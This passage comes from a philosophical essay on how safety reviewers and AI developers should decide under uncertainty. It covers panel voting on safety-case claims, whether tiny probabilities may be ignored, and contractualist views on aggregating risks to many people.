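|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the argument when both claims are true | 19.7% | 29.5% |
| Approving the argument when one claim is false | 9.3% | 6.9% |

Alabert and Farré find that voting on the claims is better if false approval and false rejection are equally bad, and that otherwise either method may be better. Suppose two of the invented developer's claims are true and the other two are in doubt. Running the system when one of the doubtful claims is false causes 9,500 extra expected deaths, while pausing when both are true causes 490. False approval is clearly worse, but voting on the conclusion saves lives overall only if, before the vote, the chance that one of the doubtful claims is false is more than about 17%. Below that level, the additional false rejections cause more deaths than the greater caution prevents.

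Adding reviewers can make a vote on the conclusion less reliable. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, considers reviewers who are better than chance but not very good. If each is right about each claim 65% of the time and both claims are true, each has only a 42% chance of accepting both, so a large panel will almost certainly reject a good argument. With four claims, the same happens even if reviewers are right about each claim 80% of the time. A vote on each claim becomes more reliable as the panel grows, provided that the reviewers' errors are independent, which they would not be if all the reviewers relied on the same test report.

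Voting on the claims is also at least as good as voting on the conclusion at reaching the right decision for the right reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) think the reasons often matter as much as the decision itself. They matter in a safety review because somebody has to repair the system. If the panel in the table votes only on the conclusion and rejects the argument, the developer learns that something is wrong but not where to look.

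When a panel votes on each claim separately, it can approve something that none of its members supports. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so every point wins by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase. In the same way, three reviewers could release a system even though each found a different flaw in its safety case. Voting on claims also gives power to whoever divides the argument into claims. When either of two claims would be enough by itself, voting on the conclusion is the more permissive method, because a majority may accept the conclusion even though a majority rejects each claim.

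The theorem applies only to yes-or-no judgements, so a panel can avoid the contradiction by following Jeffrey's advice and reporting probabilities. Suppose "yes" in the table means 99% confidence and "no" means 60%. If each reviewer multiplies their two figures, treating the claims as independent, the results are 98.0%, 59.4% and 59.4%, which average 72.3%. Averaging the figures for each claim before multiplying gives 74.0%. Either way, the doubt is more than 25%, so the developer should pause, even though a majority accepted each claim. The panel should also report the individual figures, because an average of 72% could mean that all three reviewers are moderately doubtful or that two of them have each found a serious fault.

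## May a small enough doubt be ignored?

Reviewers who ignore a remaining doubt because it is improbable enough are treating a small probability as zero, which philosophers call probability discounting. Writers on risk discuss a similar idea, de minimis thresholds, below which people may ignore a risk or treat it very differently from other risks. In the invented example, the chance of an accident is about 0.00079 if the four claims are independent. A developer that goes by expected deaths will pause the system. A developer that ignores every probability below 0.001 will count no deaths from running the system and 500 from pausing it, so it will run it.

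### Why anyone would ignore a probability

The main argument for a cut-off is that without one, a tiny chance of an enormous loss or gain can determine every choice. Suppose the developer receives an anonymous threat to kill ten trillion people in another dimension unless the system is paused. The developer puts the chance that the threat is real at one in a billion. That still makes 10,000 expected deaths, so a developer that goes by expected deaths must pause the system, even if it is certain of all four of its safety claims. If it thinks the threat is a thousand times less likely, the sender can offset this by threatening a thousand times as many people.

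This is a variation on Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks Pascal for a little money and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses it together with an older puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, and a player who went by expected money would pay any price to play. In the early eighteenth century Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring cases with a very small probability, however large the prize.

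Monton (2019) revives this proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in such situations, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith defends the weaker claim that people may discount small probabilities but do not have to.

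### Unlikely outcomes, unlikely states and tails

Kosonen sets out several exact versions of the idea. In each, the decision-maker picks a cut-off, removes something improbable, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compares the options by expected value. The versions differ in what they remove.

- In outcome discounting, the decision-maker removes every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off.
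- In state discounting, the decision-maker removes every state of the world whose probability is below the cut-off, together with whatever each option would lead to in that state.
- In tail discounting, a version that Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, named and formulated, the decision-maker lists an option's outcomes from worst to best and trims both ends. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the worst 0.1% and the best 0.1% go.

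Many versions bring the discarded possibilities back to break ties. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, all three would have the developer run its system, but the interpretation Smith prefers would not. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* explains that this interpretation sets the cut-off for any option with finitely many outcomes below the probability of its least likely outcome. This deals with the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes. But the developer's options have finitely many, so the developer would ignore nothing and would still have to take the anonymous message seriously.

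### Small risks that add up

Applying a cut-off to each risk separately can lead a developer to ignore a large combined risk. Suppose the developer owns ten systems like the one in the example, each endangering a different million people, and that accidents at different systems are independent. If it judges each system separately, it ignores a 0.079% risk ten times and runs them all. But the chance of at least one accident is 0.79%, well above the cut-off. If it judges the ten together, it counts about 7,900 expected deaths from running them and 5,000 from pausing them, so it should pause them all. Judging the systems together would change the decision even if there were only two.

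Doubts about claims accumulate in the same way. If an argument needs 100 claims and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that the argument fails can be as high as 1%. A developer that ignores every one of these doubts will be completely confident in the argument. If a failure leads to an accident 1 time in 100, as in the example, the developer would overlook about 100 expected deaths.

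Everyday precautions show that people rightly act on risks far smaller than 1 in 1,000. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, as reported in the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, point out that the chance of dying is about one in a million for every 35 miles on a bicycle or 500 miles in a car. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries an eight in a million chance of serious injury, which adds up to about one in five for someone who does it every day for 80 years.

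*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that these precautions require almost no sacrifice, so they do not show that people should make large sacrifices to avoid one-in-a-million risks. This is fair, and it applies to the invented system, because pausing it would lead to 500 deaths. But the examples show that a probability of one in a million is not negligible in itself. The essay's explanation is that people should judge the risk of driving as a whole, and the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. A driver who ignored the risk of each mile, about 1 in 500 million, would never have a reason to wear a seat belt, however far they drove.

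Judging repeated choices together is also Monton's reply to the problem of accumulation, and it works when one person makes all the choices. A commenter on the essay thinks that even this person can reason one trip at a time, because if he talks himself out of wearing a seat belt today, he can expect to do the same tomorrow. The reply is harder to apply when different people make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores its own tiny chance to save the small cost of trying, the asteroid hits. If the operators instead consider what they could achieve together, each one's decision should depend on how many others there are, including distant ones it cannot influence.

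As we group more choices together, the cut-off also removes less. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we think of each decision as part of a longer series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us always to choose the option with the highest expected moral value. For recurring risks, then, the best defence of discounting supports mostly the same choices as maximising expected value.

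### Where should the cut-off be?

Proposed cut-offs differ enormously. According to Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks that, within reason, each person may set their own. The invented developer would have to pause under any of these, because its accident risk is about eight times Buffon's cut-off, the highest of the three. But if people may choose their own cut-off, a developer that wanted to run the system could pick 1 in 1,000, and nobody would have grounds to object.

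No single cut-off gives sensible results for probabilities both just above and just below it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a cut-off of 0.00001. A 0.000011 chance of a large enough gain would still be worth more than any fixed benefit received for certain, although it is only slightly more likely than a 0.00001 chance. But no gain, however large, could make up for a reduction of a trillionth of a percent that took its probability below the cut-off.

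The usual reply is that the boundary may be vague, or that the weight given to a probability should shrink gradually. Suppose the developer gives full weight to risks of 1 in 1,000 or more, none to risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, and proportionate weight in between. It would then count the accident as 607 expected deaths instead of 791, and pause. Gradual weighting removes the sudden jump, but a risk slightly above 1 in 10,000 has some weight, so a large enough accident could still determine the decision.

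### How finely should outcomes be divided?

Whether a probability falls below the cut-off also depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 1,000. The event "at least one of the four claims is false" has a probability of 7.8%, far too high to ignore. But the developer can split it into "a claim is false and there is no accident", at 7.74%, and "a claim is false and the accident happens", at 0.078%. Only the harmless case is then above the cut-off, so the developer ignores the case that contains nearly all the expected deaths.

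Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if they are equally good. This prevents some tricks, such as dividing an accident risk into twelve monthly risks that are each small enough to ignore, but it does not help when every outcome has a slightly different value. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If there are 10,000 possible numbers, each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so outcome discounting with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 removes every possible result, even though the player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $5,000 on average.

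Tail discounting handles this well. The player would drop the ten lowest and ten highest numbers and still expect about $5,000. The developer would have to consider the chance of an accident at least as bad as a given one, so splitting accidents into separate outcomes by exact death toll would make no difference.

### Preferring the worse option

A developer that completely ignores the possibility of an accident should be indifferent to having the risk removed for free. This indifference violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse than another and is sometimes better. Using the ignored possibilities as tie-breakers solves this simple case, but Kosonen shows that outcome discounting still fails in others. Suppose, for example, that a computer picks a number from 1 to 100 and the cut-off is 3%.

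| Option | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B pays at least as much as A on every number, and more on number 50. But for both options, the chance of winning $100 is below the cut-off. If that chance is ignored, A pays $10 on 50 of the remaining 99 numbers, an average of $5.05, and B pays $10 on 49 of the remaining 98, an average of $5. Someone who ignores outcomes less likely than the cut-off will therefore choose A.

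State discounting gets this case right because it removes the numbers 50 and 51 from both options, but it can produce circular preferences when there are three options. Suppose the cut-off is 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on the number 1 and $1 otherwise. If we compare the options in pairs and group together numbers that lead to the same results, A beats B because the 2% chance of $1,000 counts. B beats C because the 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored. C beats A because the numbers 1 and 2 now lead to different results, so they are separate states with a probability of 1% each, and both are ignored. Someone with these preferences would pay a little to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with A again and less money. Comparing all three options at once avoids this cycle, but then removing C from the list can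 change the choice between A and B.

### Paying to remove an off switch

Tail discounting avoids these problems but violates another principle, independence. If one option is better than another, then a 2% chance of the better one should be preferable to a 2% chance of the worse one, as long as the other 98% is the same in both cases. In Kosonen's example, with a cut-off of 1%, the worse option is a gamble with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million, and the better option is getting nothing. In the other 98% of cases, the player wins $1. A 2% chance of the gamble means only a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which tail discounting removes. Under tail discounting, the package with the gamble is then worth $1, while the package with nothing is worth about 99 cents. This reverses the ranking, and would do so even if the possible loss were a billion dollars.

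Someone could exploit this. Suppose a player holds the package with the gamble and has the right to swap the gamble for nothing if the 2% case arises. She knows she would use this right, so in effect she holds the package worth 99 cents. She would therefore pay half a cent to give up the right. But she could have had the same package without paying, by not making the swap.

A safety decision could have the same structure without any trickster. Imagine a different system with a 0.16% chance that an alarm will go off halfway through the year. If it does, the developer can either shut the system down, which would kill 250 patients, or leave it running, with an even chance of an accident that kills a million people. There are no other risks. After an alarm, any sensible developer would shut it down. But suppose that before the launch, a developer that ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000 compares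 two designs. With an off switch, there is a 0.16% chance of 250 deaths, which the developer counts. Without one, there is a 0.08% chance of a million deaths, which it ignores. It would therefore prefer the system without an off switch, and might even pay to have the switch removed, although the expected deaths are 0.4 with the switch and 800 without it.

One proposed remedy is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute developer would keep the switch rather than pay to remove it, and would plan not to use it. When the alarm went off, it would therefore accept an even chance of a million deaths. Kosonen considers the same remedy for the player, who would have to keep a gamble with an even chance of losing $1 million when she could instead neither gain nor lose anything. Kosonen rejects the remedy because no reasonable view recommends keeping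 that gamble, even to someone who had planned to.

### Risks that already exist

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions rarely involve a tiny probability on one side and certainty on the other. More often, a choice slightly changes a probability that is already substantial. For example, a voter slightly raises a candidate's existing chance of winning. Tail discounting does not generally exclude such changes from consideration, because an outcome with a substantial probability is not in the tail.

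Strangely, this makes the developer's decision depend on the risks from other companies' systems. Suppose those systems already create a 5% chance that the same million people will die. Running the developer's own system raises this to about 5.08%, which adds about 750 expected deaths. Tail discounting with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 counts nearly all of that increase, so under this rule the developer should pause. If the world were otherwise safe, the same rule would allow it to run the system. Kosonen describes versions that avoid this by looking only at what an option changes, but she notes that these must sometimes violate a form of dominance.

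### One death or a billion

Discounting by probability alone also ignores how many people would be harmed. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, such as one against killing, and so needs a rule for acts that might break them. It rejects rounding small probabilities of wrongdoing to zero, because an agent that did so would not care whether a small risk threatened one life or a billion. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) points out that such an agent would also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

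The agent could use the ignored deaths to break ties, but only between options that are otherwise exactly equal. If the act that might kill a billion people would also cure one headache, the agent would still choose it.

Barrington proposes rounding the expected amount of wrongdoing instead of the probabilities. Suppose the developer rounds expected deaths to the nearest hundred. The accident's 791 expected deaths become 800 and still count. If the accident would kill only ten people, the expected number would be 0.008, which rounds to zero. Driving to the shops, which carries a very small risk of killing someone, is permissible for the same reason. Ten systems with 40 expected deaths each would again be ignored if assessed one at a time, and Barrington suggests rounding more finely once someone has already taken some risk. His approach fits the advice of Clymer and colleagues that worse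 catastrophes should have lower probability limits.

### Limiting value, or relying on knowledge

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, a decision-maker can put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. The standard axioms of expected utility theory in fact require such a limit, as Kosonen notes. For example, the developer could measure the badness of d deaths as

d / (1 + d/1,000,000).

Five hundred deaths then count as almost exactly 500, a million count as 500,000, and no number of deaths counts as more than a million. The anonymous message no longer determines the decision, because a one in a billion chance of the worst possible outcome counts as only a thousandth of a death. The rule needs no cut-off and does not violate independence. The developer would run its system, since a 0.00079 chance of an accident now counts as about 396 deaths.

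This approach makes the value of a life depend on unrelated events. If a disaster elsewhere had already killed ten million people, the deaths of the 500 patients would count as only about four deaths, and the risk of the accident as about six. The developer should then pause, even though nothing about its system or its patients has changed. Beckstead and Thomas raise this problem for every theory that limits the influence of tiny probabilities in this general way. They find a lower limit on value especially hard to believe, because additional years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of suffering.

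Another option is to treat everything one knows as certain and then maximise expected value. The developer presumably knows that nobody is going to kill ten trillion people in another dimension. Kosonen argues that this rule too allows exploitation. Suppose a player knows that she will not guess all seven numbers in a lottery, but does not know that she will guess fewer than five. A ticket that pays only for seven correct numbers is worthless to her, while one that pays a modest prize for five or more is worth something. If she then learns that she has five right, she no longer knows that at least one of the other two is wrong, and would swap the modest ticket for the seven-number one. Beforehand, she would pay to prevent that swap. In the invented example, the rule would not help much anyway, since nobody who is 95% confident in a list of hazards knows that it is complete.

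Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for using zero. Evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and the paper argues that in some of these cases we have good reason to round the probability down. This avoids a cut-off based on what people are willing to ignore. However, if the evidence cannot distinguish a doubt of zero from a doubt of 1 in 10,000, it supports the whole range between them. A developer that picks zero chooses the most favourable value in that range, while judging options by their worst case would mean using 1 in 10,000.

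### Accepting tiny probabilities

Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, of a large enough finite gain is better than a modest benefit for certain. He admits that this is counterintuitive but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites findings that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and that many people consider an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

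Beckstead and Thomas show why every position has a consequence that is hard to accept. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. He then offers 100 years at about 99.8%, and keeps going. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. You can refuse one of the swaps, accept that the final ticket is better than the first, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better.

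Discounters refuse a swap at some point, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers this a strength. Beckstead and Thomas show what such a refusal involves, using a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The raffle seems much better if a win usually saves 10,000 people but in one case out of 100 saves only 999. After 1,000 such changes, 99 out of 100 wins save a vast number of people and the other saves nobody. Anyone who thinks this no better than the original raffle must reject at least one of the changes, even though each would almost certainly save ten times as many people after a win and at worst save one fewer.

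Accepting the final ticket has its own problems. A St Petersburg game with prizes in units of value would be better than any prize it could pay, so a player who had just won would always want to exchange the winnings for another game. With a few weak assumptions, accepting the ticket also implies that any chance of an infinite gain is better than any guaranteed finite gain. Wilkinson still thinks the alternatives are worse, partly because they make choices depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends that argument against recent objections. Tarsney prefers a middle position in which reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

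This dispute is about probabilities far smaller than any in the developer's table. For ordinary safety claims, the developer can leave out a doubt if the total expected harm from all the doubts it leaves out is too small to change the decision. One more claim with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong would add about 0.01 expected deaths, and it would take thousands of such claims to matter. If the possible accident were a thousand times larger, a few dozen such claims would add several hundred expected deaths.

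## How are people's claims weighed before and after the outcome is known?

Comparing options by expected deaths means adding up the harms to different people and choosing the smaller total. Some philosophers reject this even when nothing is uncertain. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. Stopping the shocks requires interrupting a World Cup broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If we add up the viewers' annoyance, it outweighs Jones's pain once the audience is large enough. Steuwer thinks it is clear that we should interrupt the broadcast anyway.

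The usual explanation is that no single person suffers the combined harm. Each viewer misses fifteen minutes of football, however many other viewers there are, while Jones is in agony. People often accept a small harm to spare themselves a larger one, but in that case the same person bears both. Critics say adding up harms across millions of people ignores the "separateness of persons".

### Full, partial and no aggregation

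In ethics, aggregation means combining the moral claims of different people. Philosophers distinguish three views about when to do it:

- **Full aggregation.** Claims always add up, so enough small claims can outweigh any large one.
- **No aggregation.** We should compare claims one against one, so no number of weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one.
- **Partial aggregation.** Many claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it.

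Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, uses two questions to distinguish these views. The first is whether there is any number of people we should save from paraplegia instead of saving one young adult's life. The second is whether there is any number we should spare a mild, day-long headache instead of saving that life. He cites an online survey that asked 532 people both questions.

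| View | Paraplegia | Headaches | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No | 64% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31% |

Most respondents were philosophy students in London or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the subject probably answered more often than others.

### The Aggregate Relevant Claims view

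The best-known version of partial aggregation is Voorhoeve's own, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
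5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each by its strength.

Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 40, a broken arm 5 and a headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. If one person faces death and three others face paraplegia, the three claims are relevant, and their total of 120 outweighs 100. A million people's claims to avoid a headache add up to 10,000, but each is far below the cut-off of 10, so none counts and we should save the life.

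The cut-off of a tenth is invented, and Voorhoeve gives a test instead of a number. A person who can use his own medicine either to save himself from paraplegia or to save a stranger's life may permissibly save himself, though saving the stranger would be admirable. Claims against paraplegia are therefore relevant to a death. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims against headaches are irrelevant. The philosopher John Halstead objects that such tests may be ad hoc, designed to produce the verdicts people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles ought to fit both our confident judgements and our deeper ideals. The test has some independent support, because most people already recognise a limit to the sacrifices that morality demands, but it does not establish exactly where that limit lies.

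More troubling, the view can rank options in a circle. With the figures above, three cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and 30 broken arms outweigh three cases of paraplegia, but one death outweighs any number of broken arms. Adding the same claim to both sides can also reverse a verdict. Ten broken arms (50) outweigh one case of paraplegia (40). If we add one death to each side, the broken arms become irrelevant because they are now weighed against a death, and the side with the paraplegia wins.

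Patrick Tomlin argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that limited aggregation violates plausible consistency conditions. Mann defends the view against him in *The relevance view* and develops the defence further in a doctoral thesis (Mann 2026). A defender can reply that relevance is supposed to depend on what a claim competes with, but then nobody can tell which of two groups has the better case without knowing who else needs help.

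### Two ways to handle risk

Voorhoeve's five steps cover harms that are certain. When a harm is only possible, we also need to know how strong a claim against it is, and there are two standard answers.

The ex ante rule weighs each person's expected loss, so a 1% chance of dying gives someone a claim one hundredth as strong as a claim against certain death. If we know that someone will die, the ex post rule gives that person a claim of full strength, even if we do not know who it will be.

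In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) tests the ex ante rule with a case called Identified vs Statistical Lives. A lottery will select 800 people from eight million New Yorkers. We can either save those 800 from being killed or save one Californian, Ted.

Each New Yorker has a one in 10,000 chance of selection. Under the ex ante rule, and with the strengths above, each has a claim of 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01, no stronger than a claim against a headache. These claims are irrelevant next to Ted's claim of 100, so the rule requires us to save Ted and let 800 people die. The ex post rule requires us to save the 800, because we know that they will die if we don't.

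Francis thinks the ex ante verdict is plainly false and uses a more extreme case to show why. If a lottery will pick a trillion victims from a quintillion inhabitants of another galaxy, each inhabitant faces a one in a million risk. The ex ante rule apparently implies that we should save Ted's left hand instead of a trillion lives. The verdict also depends on timing. If we choose just after the draw, when everyone knows the 800 names, the same rule implies that we should save the 800.

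Health services face a less clear-cut version of this choice when they weigh treating HIV against preventing it. They can identify the patients who need antiretroviral drugs but not the people whom prevention would save, even if prevention would save more. *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* examines Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler's argument that, because all lives have equal worth, there is no moral reason to favour the patients.

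The ex ante rule can also let many headaches outweigh a death, which partial aggregation was supposed to prevent. Suppose a villain will kill one person chosen at random from a town of 10,000 unless we stop him, and stopping him would give headaches to a million people elsewhere. Each resident has a claim of only 0.01, so the headaches are relevant, and their total of 10,000 outweighs the residents' total of 100. If the villain had named his victim, no number of headaches would have justified letting him go ahead. Joe Horton considers this kind of result enough to reject a theory.

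Francis answers that we do treat unidentified victims differently from identified ones. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015. If these deaths are proportional to economic activity, making in-flight entertainment systems causes 100 to 330 of them a year. It isn't obvious that we should stop making the systems, although we probably would if production were certain to kill several people we could name. The example shows that many people have this intuition, but they may have it only because deaths from pollution are hard to picture.

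### Frick's pluralism

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante rule but does not think it covers all of morality. He works within Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. On Frick's pluralist view, the ex ante rule captures what we owe to each person individually, and our reasons for meeting these obligations usually favour someone like Ted. But on his view we also have reasons to make people's lives go better, and these can favour saving the 800.

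The second kind of reason cannot just be the sum of well-being, because then enough headaches could again outweigh a death. It has to allow deaths to be added up against other deaths, but not headaches against a death. Francis objects that anyone who could state such a rule would already have a complete account of partial aggregation under risk, and would no longer need the ex ante rule. This objection is strong if the ex ante rule is used only to determine which choice is right. It is weaker if the rule also helps explain, for example, why Ted would have a grievance that no single New Yorker has. But that grievance can at most decide close cases, and a choice between one life and 800 is not close.

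### A vaccine that will kill about 100 children

The standard test case for the ex post rule is a vaccination program. We could vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease. Each child has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine, whatever happens to the others. If the disease is bad enough, vaccination is in every child's interest, yet we should expect about 100 children to die. The probability that none will die is less than one in 10⁴³.

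Suppose that each child would certainly catch the disease without the vaccine, and that it is as bad as a broken arm. Under the ex ante rule, each child avoids a harm of 5 in return for an expected loss of 0.0001, so nobody has a claim against the programme. Under the ex post rule, the children who will die have claims of 100. The other children's claims do not count against these, so the rule forbids the vaccine.

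How serious this problem is depends on whether, and how far, claims can be aggregated. Under partial aggregation, claims to avoid a disease as bad as paraplegia would be relevant to a death, and 100 million of them would easily outweigh 100 deaths. The problem therefore arises only for diseases that are bad enough to justify a tiny risk of death but too mild to be relevant to death itself. Without any aggregation, the ex post rule forbids the vaccine for every non-fatal disease.

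One reply is that children who stand to gain from the whole package would withdraw their claims against its risks. Another is that what matters is people's actual interests, and vaccination turns out to be against the interests of those it kills. Both replies have some force, but the first needs to explain when someone who cannot speak for themselves has withdrawn a claim, and the second would also count against many ordinary activities that predictably kill a few people.

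*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes Frick's own vaccine case, which he uses to attack the idea behind the ex post rule. A virus will kill a million children unless we make one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Now suppose only one child, Clara, has the virus. It makes sense to give her the second vaccine, and she has no complaint if it fails. A child in the large group who gets that vaccine faces the same risk for the same benefit. But on the ex post rule she does have a complaint if she dies, apparently because somebody else would have died if she had not. Frick thinks this amounts to combining different people's complaints.

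Defenders such as Michael Otsuka reply that the victim will be a real person, and that not knowing who she is doesn't justify treating her death as a small risk. This explains why her death matters, but not why Clara's death would matter less.

### Testing a policy stage by stage

The ex ante rule also seems to permit some terrible policies. Suppose a government will pick a few citizens at random and force them to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. If the research is valuable enough, the policy is in everyone's interest beforehand, since each person will probably benefit from the discoveries and is very unlikely to be picked.

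Frick rules this out with a decomposition test. When a policy involves several stages of voluntary action, the action at each stage must be justifiable to every person at the time it happens. The experiments fail this test once the researchers have an unwilling subject in front of them, because that person is then certain to suffer severe pain. The vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky children after the injection.

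The test separates the two cases well, but it depends on what people have to do later, not on how much anyone suffers. If a machine picked the subjects and carried out the experiments, the government would act only once, when it turned the machine on, and the policy might pass. The test also doesn't help the 800 New Yorkers, because the choice to save Ted is a single action taken before the draw.

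### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that an option can be in everyone's interest beforehand and still be wrong. Two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight. The second fully restores one boy's sight and leaves the other's severely impaired, and each boy is equally likely to be the one cured. The results below use a scale where full sight is worth 1.

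| Medicine | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected value for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine is better for each boy in expectation. But suppose Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. If she knew which boy would be unlucky, she would choose the equal medicine, whether it was Bill or Adam. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that rationality requires her to choose it now. They add that a guardian who approved the risky medicine for his boy would do so only out of ignorance. If Teresa could easily have found out who would lose, she could not excuse her choice to that boy by saying that his guardian had agreed.

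This is a strong argument for saving the 800 New Yorkers. Whichever names the lottery selects, someone who knew them would save 800 people instead of one.

The principle applies only when the decision-maker would make the same choice in every possible state of the world. It does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone will share the same fate. It also allows for fairness. If an equal chance of a cure makes an unequal result less unfair, Teresa should take that into account, and might then prefer the risky medicine.

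Strictly, the principle does not settle the vaccine case either, because a fully informed decision-maker would approve the programme in the almost impossible event that no child dies. Rejecting the programme on this principle requires either ignoring that event, whose probability is below one in 10⁴³, or finding a version of the principle that allows for probabilities.

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues against the obvious rule of working out which claims are relevant in each possible outcome, discounting them by the probability of that outcome and adding them up. Anne, a miner, will die underground unless we try to rescue her, but the same money could cure a very large number of sore throats. Suppose the rescue has a 99% chance of success, and saving a life counts for 100 and curing a sore throat for 0.01. If the rescue would succeed, the sore throats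 are irrelevant, and Anne's claim counts for 99 after discounting. If it would fail, nobody has a stronger claim than the people with sore throats, so their claims are relevant. Two million of them, discounted to 1%, count for 200, so the rule would leave Anne to die. Steuwer also considers comparing claims across different outcomes, but finds that implausible too.

Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, gives a simpler ex post rule that compares the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. Under this rule, we should rescue Anne, because the strongest complaint against abandoning her has an expected strength of 99. The rule also forbids the vaccine without having to ignore a small probability. But the strongest complaint is a death whether we save Ted or the 800, so the rule by itself permits either choice.

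Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also discuss a US health task force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The task force judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits, but routine screening would still have greatly helped the women whose cancer it caught early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors, who act for individual patients, should not recommend something they expect to be bad for a patient. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who will end up worst off, and might therefore move money from other services to make screening less burdensome.

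### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two rules by looking back from the outcome, as the ex post rule does, but letting people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it fires, Smith can object to both the risk and the harm, and these objections can be added together because they belong to the same person, even if different people's objections cannot be.

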